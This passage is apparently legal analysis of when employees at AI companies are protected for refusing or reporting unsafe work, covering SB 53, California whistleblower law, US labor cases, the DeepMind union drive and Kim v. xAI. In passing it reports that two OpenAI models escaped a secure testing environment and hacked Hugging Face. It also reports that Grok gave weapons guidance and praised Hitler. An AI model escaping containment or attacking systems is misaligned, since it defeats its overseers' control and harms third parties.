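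It can be hard to tell what a framework promises. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested this one could not, although it admitted it had no definitive way to measure the ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", but the general counsel of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, said it didn't look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

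An engineer who had refused to release that model could have lost even though an expert on the law agreed with her, because a refusal claim requires an actual violation. She would also have had no official ruling to guide her, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

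The court in *Nejadian* added that even if the county's guidelines had been binding rules, they let officials grant exceptions. A clause in the framework that lets executives waive the test could defeat an engineer's claim in the same way, so she should check for one before refusing.

The company might also drop its promise the day before the release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the change but doesn't specify whether the old promise binds it in the meantime. The company would argue that the change took effect at once, while the engineer could answer that it must comply with the framework the public can read. Her argument fits the purpose of a transparency law better, but no court appears to have decided the point.

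When it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework. If the summary hides the fact that the company skipped the test, the company may violate the act's separate ban on false statements about compliance. Admitting that it skipped the test would avoid that violation, but the company would still have broken its promise.

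Reporting the order is safer than refusing it. Any employee can report under section 1102.5(b) before the release if she has reasonable cause to believe that it would violate the framework. Aaron Killgore's employer argued that nobody could break environmental law until the Army signed the assessment, which was still unfinished when the firm dismissed him, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply to actions an employer takes against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, so what the engineer discloses still matters. She can usually describe a missing test without revealing how the model works.

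### The training run

SB 53 doesn't prohibit dangerous training. A company's framework must cover how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, but the act doesn't require a rule about when to stop training. If the company has promised to pause training once a model reaches a certain level of capability, the researcher can rely on that promise as the engineer did. Otherwise she can't identify a violation, and section 1102.5(c) doesn't protect her even if she is right about the danger.

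Federal criminal law is unlikely to protect an employee who refuses to help train a model. It prohibits teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it in a violent crime, but the staff training a model don't know of any such person.

A stricter version of SB 53 could protect some researchers who refuse work. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then asked California to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Under such a rule, a researcher could refuse to continue an unmonitored run, but she still could not refuse a monitored one merely because she thought the model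 was too dangerous to build.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk, even if she is reasonably mistaken about it. A colleague doing the same work who isn't covered could make the same report and have no protection. Both would risk dismissal if they kept refusing the work.

### Is a general policy against bioterrorism enough?

The researcher's remaining option in California is the judge-made claim for wrongful discharge, which requires a public policy based on enacted law. The most obvious source of such a policy is section 11549.63(c) of the Government Code, from the California Legislature's *California SB 896 Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024). It states that the speed of generative AI's development "necessitates proactive guardrails to protect against potential risks or malicious uses", and it lists bioterrorism first among them. A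 former xAI engineer relies on the section in the complaint over his dismissal, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026).

On a quick reading, the section meets the four conditions from *Stevenson*. It is in a statute, it protects the public, it was in force before any dismissal today, and preventing bioterrorism is surely a fundamental concern.

But the section is a legislative finding, which explains why lawmakers acted and imposes no duties. The act's duties fall on state agencies. For example, they must label AI-written messages to the public, and the Office of Emergency Services must analyze AI's threats to critical infrastructure. The researcher could fairly read the finding as reaching beyond government, since the sentence before it condemns discrimination in the "design, development, deployment, or use of AI systems", but it still doesn't prohibit a private company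 from doing anything. The company could finish the training run and add guardrails before release without contradicting the section.

The check from *Foley* and *Green* leads to the same result, because an employee can lawfully agree to work on a lawful training run. The aviation regulations in *Green* also required manufacturers to inspect their parts, whereas section 11549.63(c) doesn't require a developer to do anything in particular.

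The legislative history doesn't help her either. Governor Newsom signed SB 896 on September 29, 2024, the same day he vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases. A company would argue that judges should not read that ban into SB 896's general finding.

SB 53's findings fit her case somewhat better, because they concern private developers and mention biological attacks. They say that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but this is also an expectation rather than a duty. Her lawyer should cite both acts, though she would probably lose.

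Section 11549.63(c) would give stronger support to an employee who refused to remove safeguards. If a manager ordered her to remove a model's protections against requests for help with biological weapons, firing her for refusing would conflict directly with the section's call for guardrails. No court appears to have decided whether the section can support either claim.

### The same assignments in New York and Germany

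New York's section 740 would give all three employees more protection, because it requires only a reasonable belief. Until the amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, an employee who refused to publish a false statement or skip a promised test could cite SB 53, but it is unclear whether a New York court would count a violation of another state's law.

The difference is greatest for the researcher. Section 740 can protect her refusal even though the training run is lawful. The company would argue that the danger was speculative because nobody could be hurt until someone obtained the finished model and misused it. She would need evidence of the danger, such as tests in which an earlier version gave expert-level help. If she had only a general fear of where AI is heading, she would be in much the same position as Grace Pierce.

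In Germany, as in California, a refusal is protected only if the order is actually unlawful. An employee told to publish a false statement might have to rely on a law other than the AI Act, such as the rules against misleading advertising. The engineer has a stronger case, because the AI Act requires companies to test the most powerful models, whatever they have promised. But the act leaves room for argument about whether a particular test is necessary.

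The researcher could refuse on grounds of conscience. Her case closely resembles that of the scientists who refused to help develop a drug they thought could be used in nuclear war, because she also fears that lawful research will assist mass killing. A large AI company would usually struggle to show that it had no other suitable work for her.

In the table, an asterisk marks an answer that depends on a question no court appears to have decided.

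| Assignment | California | New York | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a false statement about catastrophic risk | Refusal: protected if the statement would actually violate SB 53\*. Report: protected with reasonable cause | Refusal and report: protected with a reasonable belief in a violation; coverage of AI transparency rules is uncertain until 2027\* | Refusal: protected if the statement is actually unlawful. Report: protected with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law that the directive covers |
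| Release a model without a promised test | Refusal: protected if the framework actually requires the test\*. Report: protected with reasonable cause | Same as for the false statement\* | Refusal: protected if the AI Act actually requires the test\*. Report: protected with reasonable grounds, if national law covers the AI Act\* |
| Continue a lawful but dangerous training run | Refusal: probably not protected\*. Report: protected for covered employees with reasonable cause\* | Refusal and report: protected with a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger\* | Refusal: possibly protected on grounds of conscience\*. Report: protected only with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach\* |

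### Contractors and federal work

A self-employed contractor in California who turned down any of these assignments would have no claim under SB 53 or section 1102.5. She could decline illegal work without breaching her contract, but the company would not have to hire her again. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is really an employee.

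A tester on a staffing agency's payroll has a firmer basis for a claim. Section 1102.5 also applies to a "client employer", which broadly means a business that uses another firm's workers in its ordinary operations. If the AI company had her removed for refusing to falsify a result, she might be able to sue both the company and the agency. In New York, Section 740 covers many self-employed contractors. The EU directive covers such contractors only when they report, and Germany's dismissal rules protect only employees.

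SB 53 is weaker for work done for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the government's lawful activity, so a company might not violate the act's ban on false statements by misstating the dangers of a lawful military project, unless it also misdescribed its compliance with its own framework.

The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A contract that only sets a delivery date probably creates no such conflict, because the company could have run the test earlier. A contract that prohibits outside testing of a classified model might create one, in which case skipping the test would not violate SB 53 and the engineer would lose her grounds for refusing.

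Section 1102.5 still applies to a private company's work for the government. In Killgore's case, the Ninth Circuit treated his warning to the Army's project leader as a report to a government agency, even though she had given him the order he objected to. An engineer who tells the agency's project manager about a skipped test may therefore have made a protected report. Separate federal statutes protect employees of government contractors who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. These statutes could help a researcher whose report falls outside SB 53.

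## Does refusing together give more protection?

Employees in the United States are often safer refusing work together than alone, because federal labor law protects collective action even if they have no union and nobody has ordered them to break the law. But the action must concern their own working conditions, and staff at AI companies have mostly objected to how customers use the companies' products. The law also protects a walkout more readily than a refusal to do one task, and an employee who objects to a single project usually wants to refuse only that work.

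### The freezing machine shop

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to take part in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Employees engage in concerted activity when they act together, or on behalf of others, over their working conditions. If an employer dismisses someone for this, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay.

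On January 5, 1959, machinists at Washington Aluminum in Baltimore arrived at a bitterly cold shop. The building was uninsulated, the temperature outside had fallen to 11°F, and the main furnace had broken down overnight. Several of the men had complained about the cold before. The foreman said that if they had any guts they would go home, and seven of the eight did. They had no union. The company's president fired them that morning for leaving without permission.

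In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's order to reinstate the men who had walked out. A lower court had ruled against them because they left without giving the company a chance to meet a demand. The Supreme Court answered that employees without a representative had to speak for themselves as best they could. The company could not rely on its rule against leaving without permission, because such a rule would let it forbid almost any strike. The company was already repairing the furnace, which might have made the walkout unwise, but this did not change the outcome because the men were still in a dispute over their working conditions.

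This is much more generous than the workplace-safety rule in *Whirlpool*, because the machinists did not have to fear death or serious injury or show that they had no time to call an inspector. But employers need not pay strikers, and since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) they have been able to hire permanent replacements for employees who strike over pay or conditions. Strikers who have been replaced can return only when a suitable job opens up.

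### One driver and his union's contract

James Brown drove a garbage truck in Detroit for City Disposal Systems. On a Saturday in May 1979, another truck with brake trouble nearly hit his. The following Monday, his own truck needed repairs, and a supervisor told him to drive the other one. Brown refused because of the brakes and asked a second supervisor whether he would "put the garbage ahead of the safety of the men". The company fired him that day. Its contract with Brown's union let drivers refuse unsafe vehicles unless the refusal was "unjustified", but Brown had not mentioned it.

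In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a driver named Brown had engaged in concerted activity even though he refused alone, because he was enforcing a promise the drivers had won together in their contract. He needed only an honest and reasonable belief that the contract let him refuse. Justice O'Connor argued in dissent that the ruling gave the National Labor Relations Board a contract dispute that Congress had left to the ordinary legal process.

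The majority did not decide whether the law protected Brown's refusal, because a union contract can limit how employees enforce its terms. Many contracts include a no-strike clause, for example, and employees who break one generally lose legal protection.

An employee without a union contract is in a weaker position. In *Meyers Industries* (1984), the board ruled that a lone employee's complaint is not concerted merely because colleagues would presumably share it. It can be concerted if the employee speaks for a colleague or is trying to start group action. An engineer who plans to refuse an assignment therefore has a stronger case if she first talks to colleagues and, with their agreement, says that she is speaking for them too.

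*City Disposal* also suggests that if a union contract at an AI company let engineers decline military projects, an engineer who invoked that clause would be enforcing a right that all her colleagues shared. It should then matter much less that she objected to the customer and not to her own working conditions.

### Abnormally dangerous conditions

Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike. They therefore do not violate a no-strike clause, and the employer cannot permanently replace them as strikers.

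In *Gateway Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a union relying on section 502 needs "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger, and that an honest fear is not enough. The miners in that case had refused to work under foremen who had falsified records of the airflow underground. The section covers only dangers at the employees' own workplace, so a team worried about a product's users could not rely on it.

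### Who is outside the act

The act excludes supervisors, who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managerial employees, who make and carry out the employer's policies. A senior researcher who manages nobody is probably covered. A team leader who decides who works on which training run may not be, and someone who writes the company's safety framework could count as a manager. The act therefore leaves out some of the people who know most about the risks and whose absence would hurt the company most. Excluded employees can still use laws that protect individuals, such as section 1102.5 in California.

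Some AI companies may be outside the NLRB's authority. In February 2026, the NLRB dropped a case about engineers SpaceX had fired over an open letter. The National Mediation Board, which oversees labor relations at railroads and airlines, had concluded that SpaceX fell under its own jurisdiction. According to Claims Journal (2026), this left SpaceX employees with fewer legal options. SpaceX had by then acquired xAI (Fox Business, *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*). It is unclear whether xAI's staff are in the same position.

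### Refusing one task

The act generally does not protect partial strikes, in which employees stay at work but refuse some of their tasks. In *NLRB v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1946), employees at a mail-order company's Kansas City branch refused to process orders from Chicago, where colleagues were on strike, but kept doing their other work. A federal appeals court held that they could strike but could not keep drawing wages while choosing which tasks to do.

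A group of engineers who refused to work on a military contract but kept doing their other work would closely resemble the employees in Kansas City. They would be safer walking out completely for a day, provided the walkout concerned their own working conditions.

The rule is reasonable because strikers give up their pay, while employees who refuse only certain tasks do not. But it encourages employees to disrupt more of the company's work than their objection requires. Most AI companies would presumably rather reassign three engineers than lose a whole department for a day.

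### Working conditions or the product?

Eastex, a paper company in Texas, stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter that criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The employees already earned more than the minimum, and Eastex had no power over federal law. The U.S. Supreme Court still sided with the employees in *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), because the minimum wage influences other wages. The Court added that the link between an activity and employees' interests can become so "attenuated" that the act no longer covers the activity.

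The board's lawyers applied that limit in July 2026, in the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). Microsoft had fired two employees who organized a protest at its headquarters in 2024 over its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Security staff had repeatedly told them to move the event to public property nearby. The invitation linked to campaign materials, which linked to a petition from months earlier that included a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. The lawyers thought this connection was too indirect to make better working conditions an aim of the protest, and concluded that the dismissals were lawful.

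The employees also argued that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, and therefore its profits and their pay. The lawyers rejected this as too remote. They added that attempts to change a company's products or general business policy fall outside the act, even if they affect its finances. They quoted a 2012 appeals court ruling that employees cannot gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one". An AI engineer who said that a dangerous release could ruin the company and cost her colleagues their jobs would probably get the same answer.

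The board took a broader view in *Home Depot USA* (2024), when it protected an employee who refused to remove the letters "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron. The message grew out of employees' complaints about racial discrimination at the store. According to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), the board reasoned that improving working conditions need only be one of several aims. A federal appeals court refused, on other grounds, to enforce the decision, and the board's general counsel now wants to overturn it.

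The Microsoft memo is legal advice to a regional office and does not bind the board. It still matters because employees cannot bring these cases themselves, so a charge goes no further if the general counsel declines to prosecute it. McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* quotes a lawyer who thinks such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under a different administration could decide differently.

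In 2020 Amazon fired two technology workers from a climate group, 90 minutes after the group invited thousands of colleagues to an online meeting about warehouse workers' concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* reports that the board's lawyers rejected Amazon's explanation that the pair had broken its communications rules. Amazon settled the case in 2021. Unlike workers who protest against a product, the two were campaigning for other people's working conditions, which the act covers.

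A demand for a right to refuse is somewhere in between. Employees who ask a company to cancel a military contract are trying to change its business, but those who ask only not to work on it are trying to change their own duties. Their case would be stronger if they demanded the right for all staff and let management decide whether to keep the contract, although the general counsel might still call the demand a disguised attack on the product.

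### Protests at Google and Microsoft

In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019 and published a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

A smaller group refused work. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had declined to build a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and that a senior executive then postponed the feature. Labor law would probably not have protected them, because they refused one task and objected to a customer. They succeeded because Google needed them and many colleagues agreed with them.

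Their success did not last. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Maven continued without Google, and the US military has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war (Computer Weekly).

Google responded more harshly to employee protests over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. In March 2024, an engineer interrupted a Google executive at a conference in New York, shouting that he refused to build technology that "powers genocide". Google fired him for disrupting the event. In April, employees staged sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Claims Journal reports that a complaint to the NLRB accused Google of unfairly firing about 50 workers or placing them on leave. The board does not appear to have ruled on it.

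The engineer at the conference spoke of refusing, but Google punished him for the interruption, not for declining an assignment. The sit-ins were also protests rather than refusals of an assignment. The employees' objection to the customer would face the same difficulty as the one at Microsoft, and occupying an office makes a claim harder to win. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court let a company dismiss workers who had seized its buildings, though a peaceful sit-in of a few hours is much milder.

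Microsoft dismissed more protesters in 2025. In April it fired an engineer who had interrupted its 50th anniversary event to protest its work for Israel's military, and ended the employment of a second protester who had already resigned. It fired another employee in May for interrupting a speech by its chief executive, and four in August after protests that included a sit-in at its president's office. In September, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's president thanked the newspaper for its reporting, so it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed to the decision.

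In September 2026, the National Labor Relations Board's new Republican majority made it easier for employers to discipline workers for misconduct during protected activity, such as a group protest, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026). Under the restored test, an employer can defend itself by showing that it would have punished the same behavior even without the protected activity.

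Employees who campaign about their own jobs have a stronger claim to protection. In July 2026, union leaders gave Google's chief executive a petition with 4,500 signatures demanding protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The act plainly covers that petition because job security is a working condition.

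### Google DeepMind's union drive

Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, are trying to win a contractual right to refuse work they morally object to. In spring 2026, more than 600 Google employees urged the company not to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks. Space War reports that the Pentagon then announced agreements with Google and six other companies. On May 5, DeepMind staff asked management to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and give each employee a right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

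Some were also considering "research strikes", according to The New Arab's *UK-based Google AI workers launch union bid over use of tech* (2026). They do not appear to have held one.

Management refused to recognize the unions on May 19 but agreed to talks through Acas, the public mediation service (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*). The talks produced no agreement. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Roughly 1,000 employees would be eligible for representation. By December 1 the organizers were preparing for a vote, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of eligible employees at 1,200.

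Winning the vote would not give anyone a right to refuse assignments. DeepMind's management argues that the unions could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which projects staff work on. Its legal argument is strong, because a union recognised through the statutory process can by default bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The company could agree to discuss other matters, but the law would not require it to.

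British law is more helpful than American law if staff refuse to work. A British union that wins a strike ballot and follows the required procedures can protect its members from dismissal, even if they refuse only some tasks, whereas American law does not protect such partial strikes. But for the British protection to apply, the dispute must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment, so a strike to stop the army using a product may not qualify.

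A 1977 case, *BBC v. Hearn*, suggests how the unions should phrase their demand. A broadcasting union had threatened to stop the BBC transmitting a soccer final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind staff are asking for almost exactly such a term. A senior judge later warned that unions cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment simply by demanding a new term, so the argument may not succeed.

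The organizers' bargaining power comes mostly from how hard they are to replace. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union drive, resigned over the company's military contracts. She also published a contract clause that bars staff for life from criticizing DeepMind, and the company is now considering changing it. Her resignation gave her no legal claim to her old job, but it may have won her former colleagues more freedom to speak.

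Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their models need constant maintenance, though she did not think one was close. Workers may lose some of this leverage as AI takes over more of the work. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to organize now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

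## What must a dismissed employee prove, and what does refusing cost?

An employee who sues over a dismissal for refusing an assignment must prove that the law protected the refusal and that the refusal helped cause the dismissal. California's whistleblower statute makes the causal link fairly easy to prove. But a case can take years, and even an employee who wins may already have lost shares or a work visa.

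### Standards of causation

Employers usually give some other reason for a dismissal, such as poor performance or a restructuring. How closely the employee must connect the dismissal to the protected act (the refusal or report) depends on the law:

| Standard | Where it applies | What the employee must show |
|---|---|---|
| Sole reason | Texas's judge-made claim for refusing to commit a crime | The employer had no other reason |
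| But-for cause | Federal workplace-safety complaints under section 11(c) | The employer would not have dismissed the employee without the protected act |
| Substantial motivating reason | California's wrongful-discharge tort | The protected act was more than a remote or trivial reason |
| Contributing factor | California's section 1102.5 and SB 53; the federal trucking, rail and Sarbanes-Oxley laws | The protected act played some part |

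Suppose an engineer refuses to release a model without a safety test that her company has promised to run. Her manager fires her partly for refusing and partly for missing deadlines. She loses under a sole-reason rule, and she also loses under a but-for rule if the manager would have fired her over the deadlines anyway. Under section 1102.5, she only has to prove that the refusal played some part, and the company must then prove that it would have fired her regardless.

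### Lawson v. PPG

Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint products in Lowe's home-improvement stores in Southern California. He says that in spring 2017 his supervisor, Clarence Moore, began ordering him to tint slow-selling paint in shades customers had not ordered. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained anonymously to the company's ethics hotline twice and told Moore he refused to take part.

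PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson had often missed his sales targets, and PPG had put him on a performance improvement plan that spring. Some months later, Moore and his supervisor recommended firing Lawson, and PPG did.

A federal trial judge ruled for PPG without a trial, using a three-step test from discrimination law. At the third step, the employee must prove that the employer's stated reason for the dismissal was a pretext, and the judge found that Lawson had too little evidence of this. The Ninth Circuit asked California's highest court whether this was the right test, and Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) that it was not.

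The right test is in section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code, which the legislature added in 2003 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The employee must first show that the protected act was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee "for legitimate, independent reasons" even without the protected act. An employer with a genuine complaint about someone's work can therefore lose if it also had a retaliatory reason.

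PPG warned that this would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger replied that an employer can still win before trial if its evidence on the second step is strong enough, and that the legislature had chosen the standard. PPG's worry has some basis, because an employee who expects to be fired for poor work has a reason to complain about something first. But that employee must still prove the complaint influenced the decision.

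Lawson sued over his reports, but section 1102.6 covers everything that section 1102.5 protects, including refusals. The requirement that the employer's reason be "independent" especially helps an employee who refused an unlawful order. The employer will want to call her refusal insubordination, but that is not an independent reason if it was the protected refusal itself. The employer needs a reason that would have existed had she obeyed, such as missed sales targets. She must still first prove that the order was actually illegal, as *Nejadian* requires, and *Lawson* does not help her do that.

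Kruger also wrote that the employee must prove retaliatory intent. Two years later, in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has a nearly identical test, requires no separate proof of intent. California's courts may follow that reasoning but don't have to.

### Dismissals within 90 days

Since January 2024, section 98.6 of California's Labor Code has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected act. The section covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects, so it should apply to a refusal to break the law. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason.

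The presumption probably adds only a little for an employee who refuses, because a dismissal within days of a refusal is already good evidence that the two were connected. It is more useful to someone who reported a problem quietly and lost her job two months later. It also gives employers a reason to delay a dismissal until the 90-day period has ended.

### Deadlines

The time limits differ so much that an employee can lose one claim while still having years to bring another:

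| Claim | Deadline after the dismissal | First step |
|---|---|---|
| German protection against dismissal | 3 weeks from receiving written notice | Claim in a labor court |
| Federal workplace safety, section 11(c) | 30 days | Complaint to OSHA |
| Federal trucking, rail, nuclear, consumer-product and Sarbanes-Oxley laws | 180 days | Complaint to OSHA |
| National Labor Relations Act | 6 months | Charge filed with the NLRB |
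| New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act | 1 year | Lawsuit |
| New York's section 740 | 2 years | Lawsuit |
| California's wrongful-discharge tort | 2 years | Lawsuit |
| California's section 1102.5 | 1 year for a complaint to the Labor Commissioner, generally 3 years for a lawsuit | Either |

An employee does not have to file with a government agency before suing under section 1102.5, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. The 30-day limit is the easiest to miss, since a dismissed employee may spend the first month negotiating severance pay or looking for work.

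### How often employees succeed

No official source appears to count how often employees win lawsuits under section 1102.5. The best available figures come from OSHA, which publishes the outcomes of the federal retaliation complaints it investigates. These are the totals for fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

| Law | Outcomes | OSHA found for the employee | Settled | Share with either result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
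| All laws | 19,003 | 203 | 4,570 | 25% |
| Workplace safety, section 11(c) | 12,957 | 105 | 3,443 | 27% |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 27 | 436 | 24% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 | 156 | 21% |
| Rail | 1,318 | 20 | 168 | 14% |

OSHA dismissed 57 percent of the cases. Employees withdrew most of the others and took 325 to federal court because the Labor Department had not decided them in time. OSHA found for the employee in only about 1 percent of cases, so employees who get anything nearly always get it through a settlement.

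We can learn little from these figures about refusals in particular, because OSHA does not count refusals separately from reports. The figures also don't show how much money anyone received. OSHA's decision on a case isn't final. It dismissed the complaint of Alphonse Maddin, the truck driver who left his frozen trailer, but he later won.

In another respect, the figures make the system look better than it is, because they include only complaints that OSHA accepted for investigation. OSHA received 14,125 complaints in fiscal year 2025 and opened cases on 3,352, according to its budget request. Some of the others belonged with a different agency, so not all of them should be counted as failures. More recent outcomes are hard to find. As of May 2026, the latest year on OSHA's statistics page was 2023.

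The quality of the investigations is another reason for caution. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) found that 96 percent of the investigations it sampled did not meet all the essential requirements. It looked at the region that includes California, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *OIG clears OSHA office of misconduct but documents major problems with handling*. An employee who lost there may have lost because the investigation was poor.

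### How long a claim takes

Section 11(c) gives OSHA 90 days to investigate. In early 2020 it took 279 days on average to close a case, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that 88 percent of the sampled cases in the region that includes California exceeded their legal time limits, by an average of 634 days.

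OSHA has since reduced its backlog. It assigned special teams to its oldest cases, and in fiscal year 2025 the average open case was 151 days old, down from 187 a year earlier. That number isn't comparable with the 279 days, because open cases aren't finished yet. The improvement may be hard to sustain. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, written for employers, notes that the whistleblower staff shrank from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025 while the number of cases rose.

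Lawsuits can take even longer. PPG fired Lawson in 2017. Almost five years later, in February 2022, the Ninth Circuit sent his case back to the trial court to reconsider his claim under the correct standard, according to National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who had worked on the safety of xAI's chatbot Grok, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on June 9, 2026. What follows is only his side, as alleged in his complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp* (2026).

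Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and won a promotion that December. He then began telling co-founder Jimmy Ba, who was his supervisor, and others that the company was neglecting safety. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed strengthening tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Ba responded to such warnings by saying that "AI safety is useless".

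On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim moved to the safety team full-time that month. In August he sent the legal department a report that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups, and Ba received a copy. On Friday, September 12, he briefed Elon Musk, who ran the company. He planned to demonstrate the project to the company's leaders the following week.

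On Monday, September 15, Ba told Kim that the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no reply.

If Kim can prove this account, he has good evidence of causation. xAI fired him one working day after he briefed Musk, and juries often infer from changing explanations that an employer is hiding its real reason. He also sued under section 98.6, so he can rely on the 90-day presumption. xAI could answer that it had tolerated his complaints for nine months and let him join the safety team, so the complaints were probably not why it fired him.

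Kim may have more trouble showing that the law protected his warnings, because section 1102.5(b) does not cover reports of danger alone. He cites the federal ban on teaching people to make weapons, which requires actual knowledge, but he alleges only that xAI "knew or had reason to know" that some users had violent intentions. His consumer-protection argument is more conventional. He says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe, accurate and unbiased.

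SB 53 would have suited Kim's warnings about biological weapons much better, because they concerned a catastrophic risk. He collected data on such risks as a member of the safety team, so he would probably have been a covered employee. But xAI fired him two weeks before Governor Newsom signed the act and more than three months before it took effect. Even under SB 53, he would have needed another law to protect his report on racial bias.

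Kim did not sue under section 1102.5(c), the clause on refusals. The complaint refers once to his "protected refusal to participate in violations" but describes no assignment he declined. Even if he wins, the case will therefore probably do little to settle when AI staff may refuse work.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The companies do not appear to have answered the complaint publicly since then, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

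### Other suits from AI companies

A former Meta manager who had led design work in a group that used generative AI for advertising and other products sued the company in federal court in New Jersey on August 17, 2026. *Manager says Meta fired him for refusing to sign immigration letter* (Romero, 2026) reports his claim that Meta's outside lawyers drafted a letter for him to sign in support of a colleague's immigration petition. By his account, the draft credited the colleague with about $638 million in advertising revenue and implied that the colleague had created algorithms, which the manager thought was engineers' work. He helped write a more modest version and refused to sign the original.

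He also objected that Meta gave certain Chinese employees more help with immigration than comparable colleagues of other nationalities. He says his manager told him not to worry and supplied or signed a substitute letter containing claims he had rejected. Meta cut off his access in August 2024 and ended his employment the next month. He says the company later blamed poor performance, which no document from the time mentioned.

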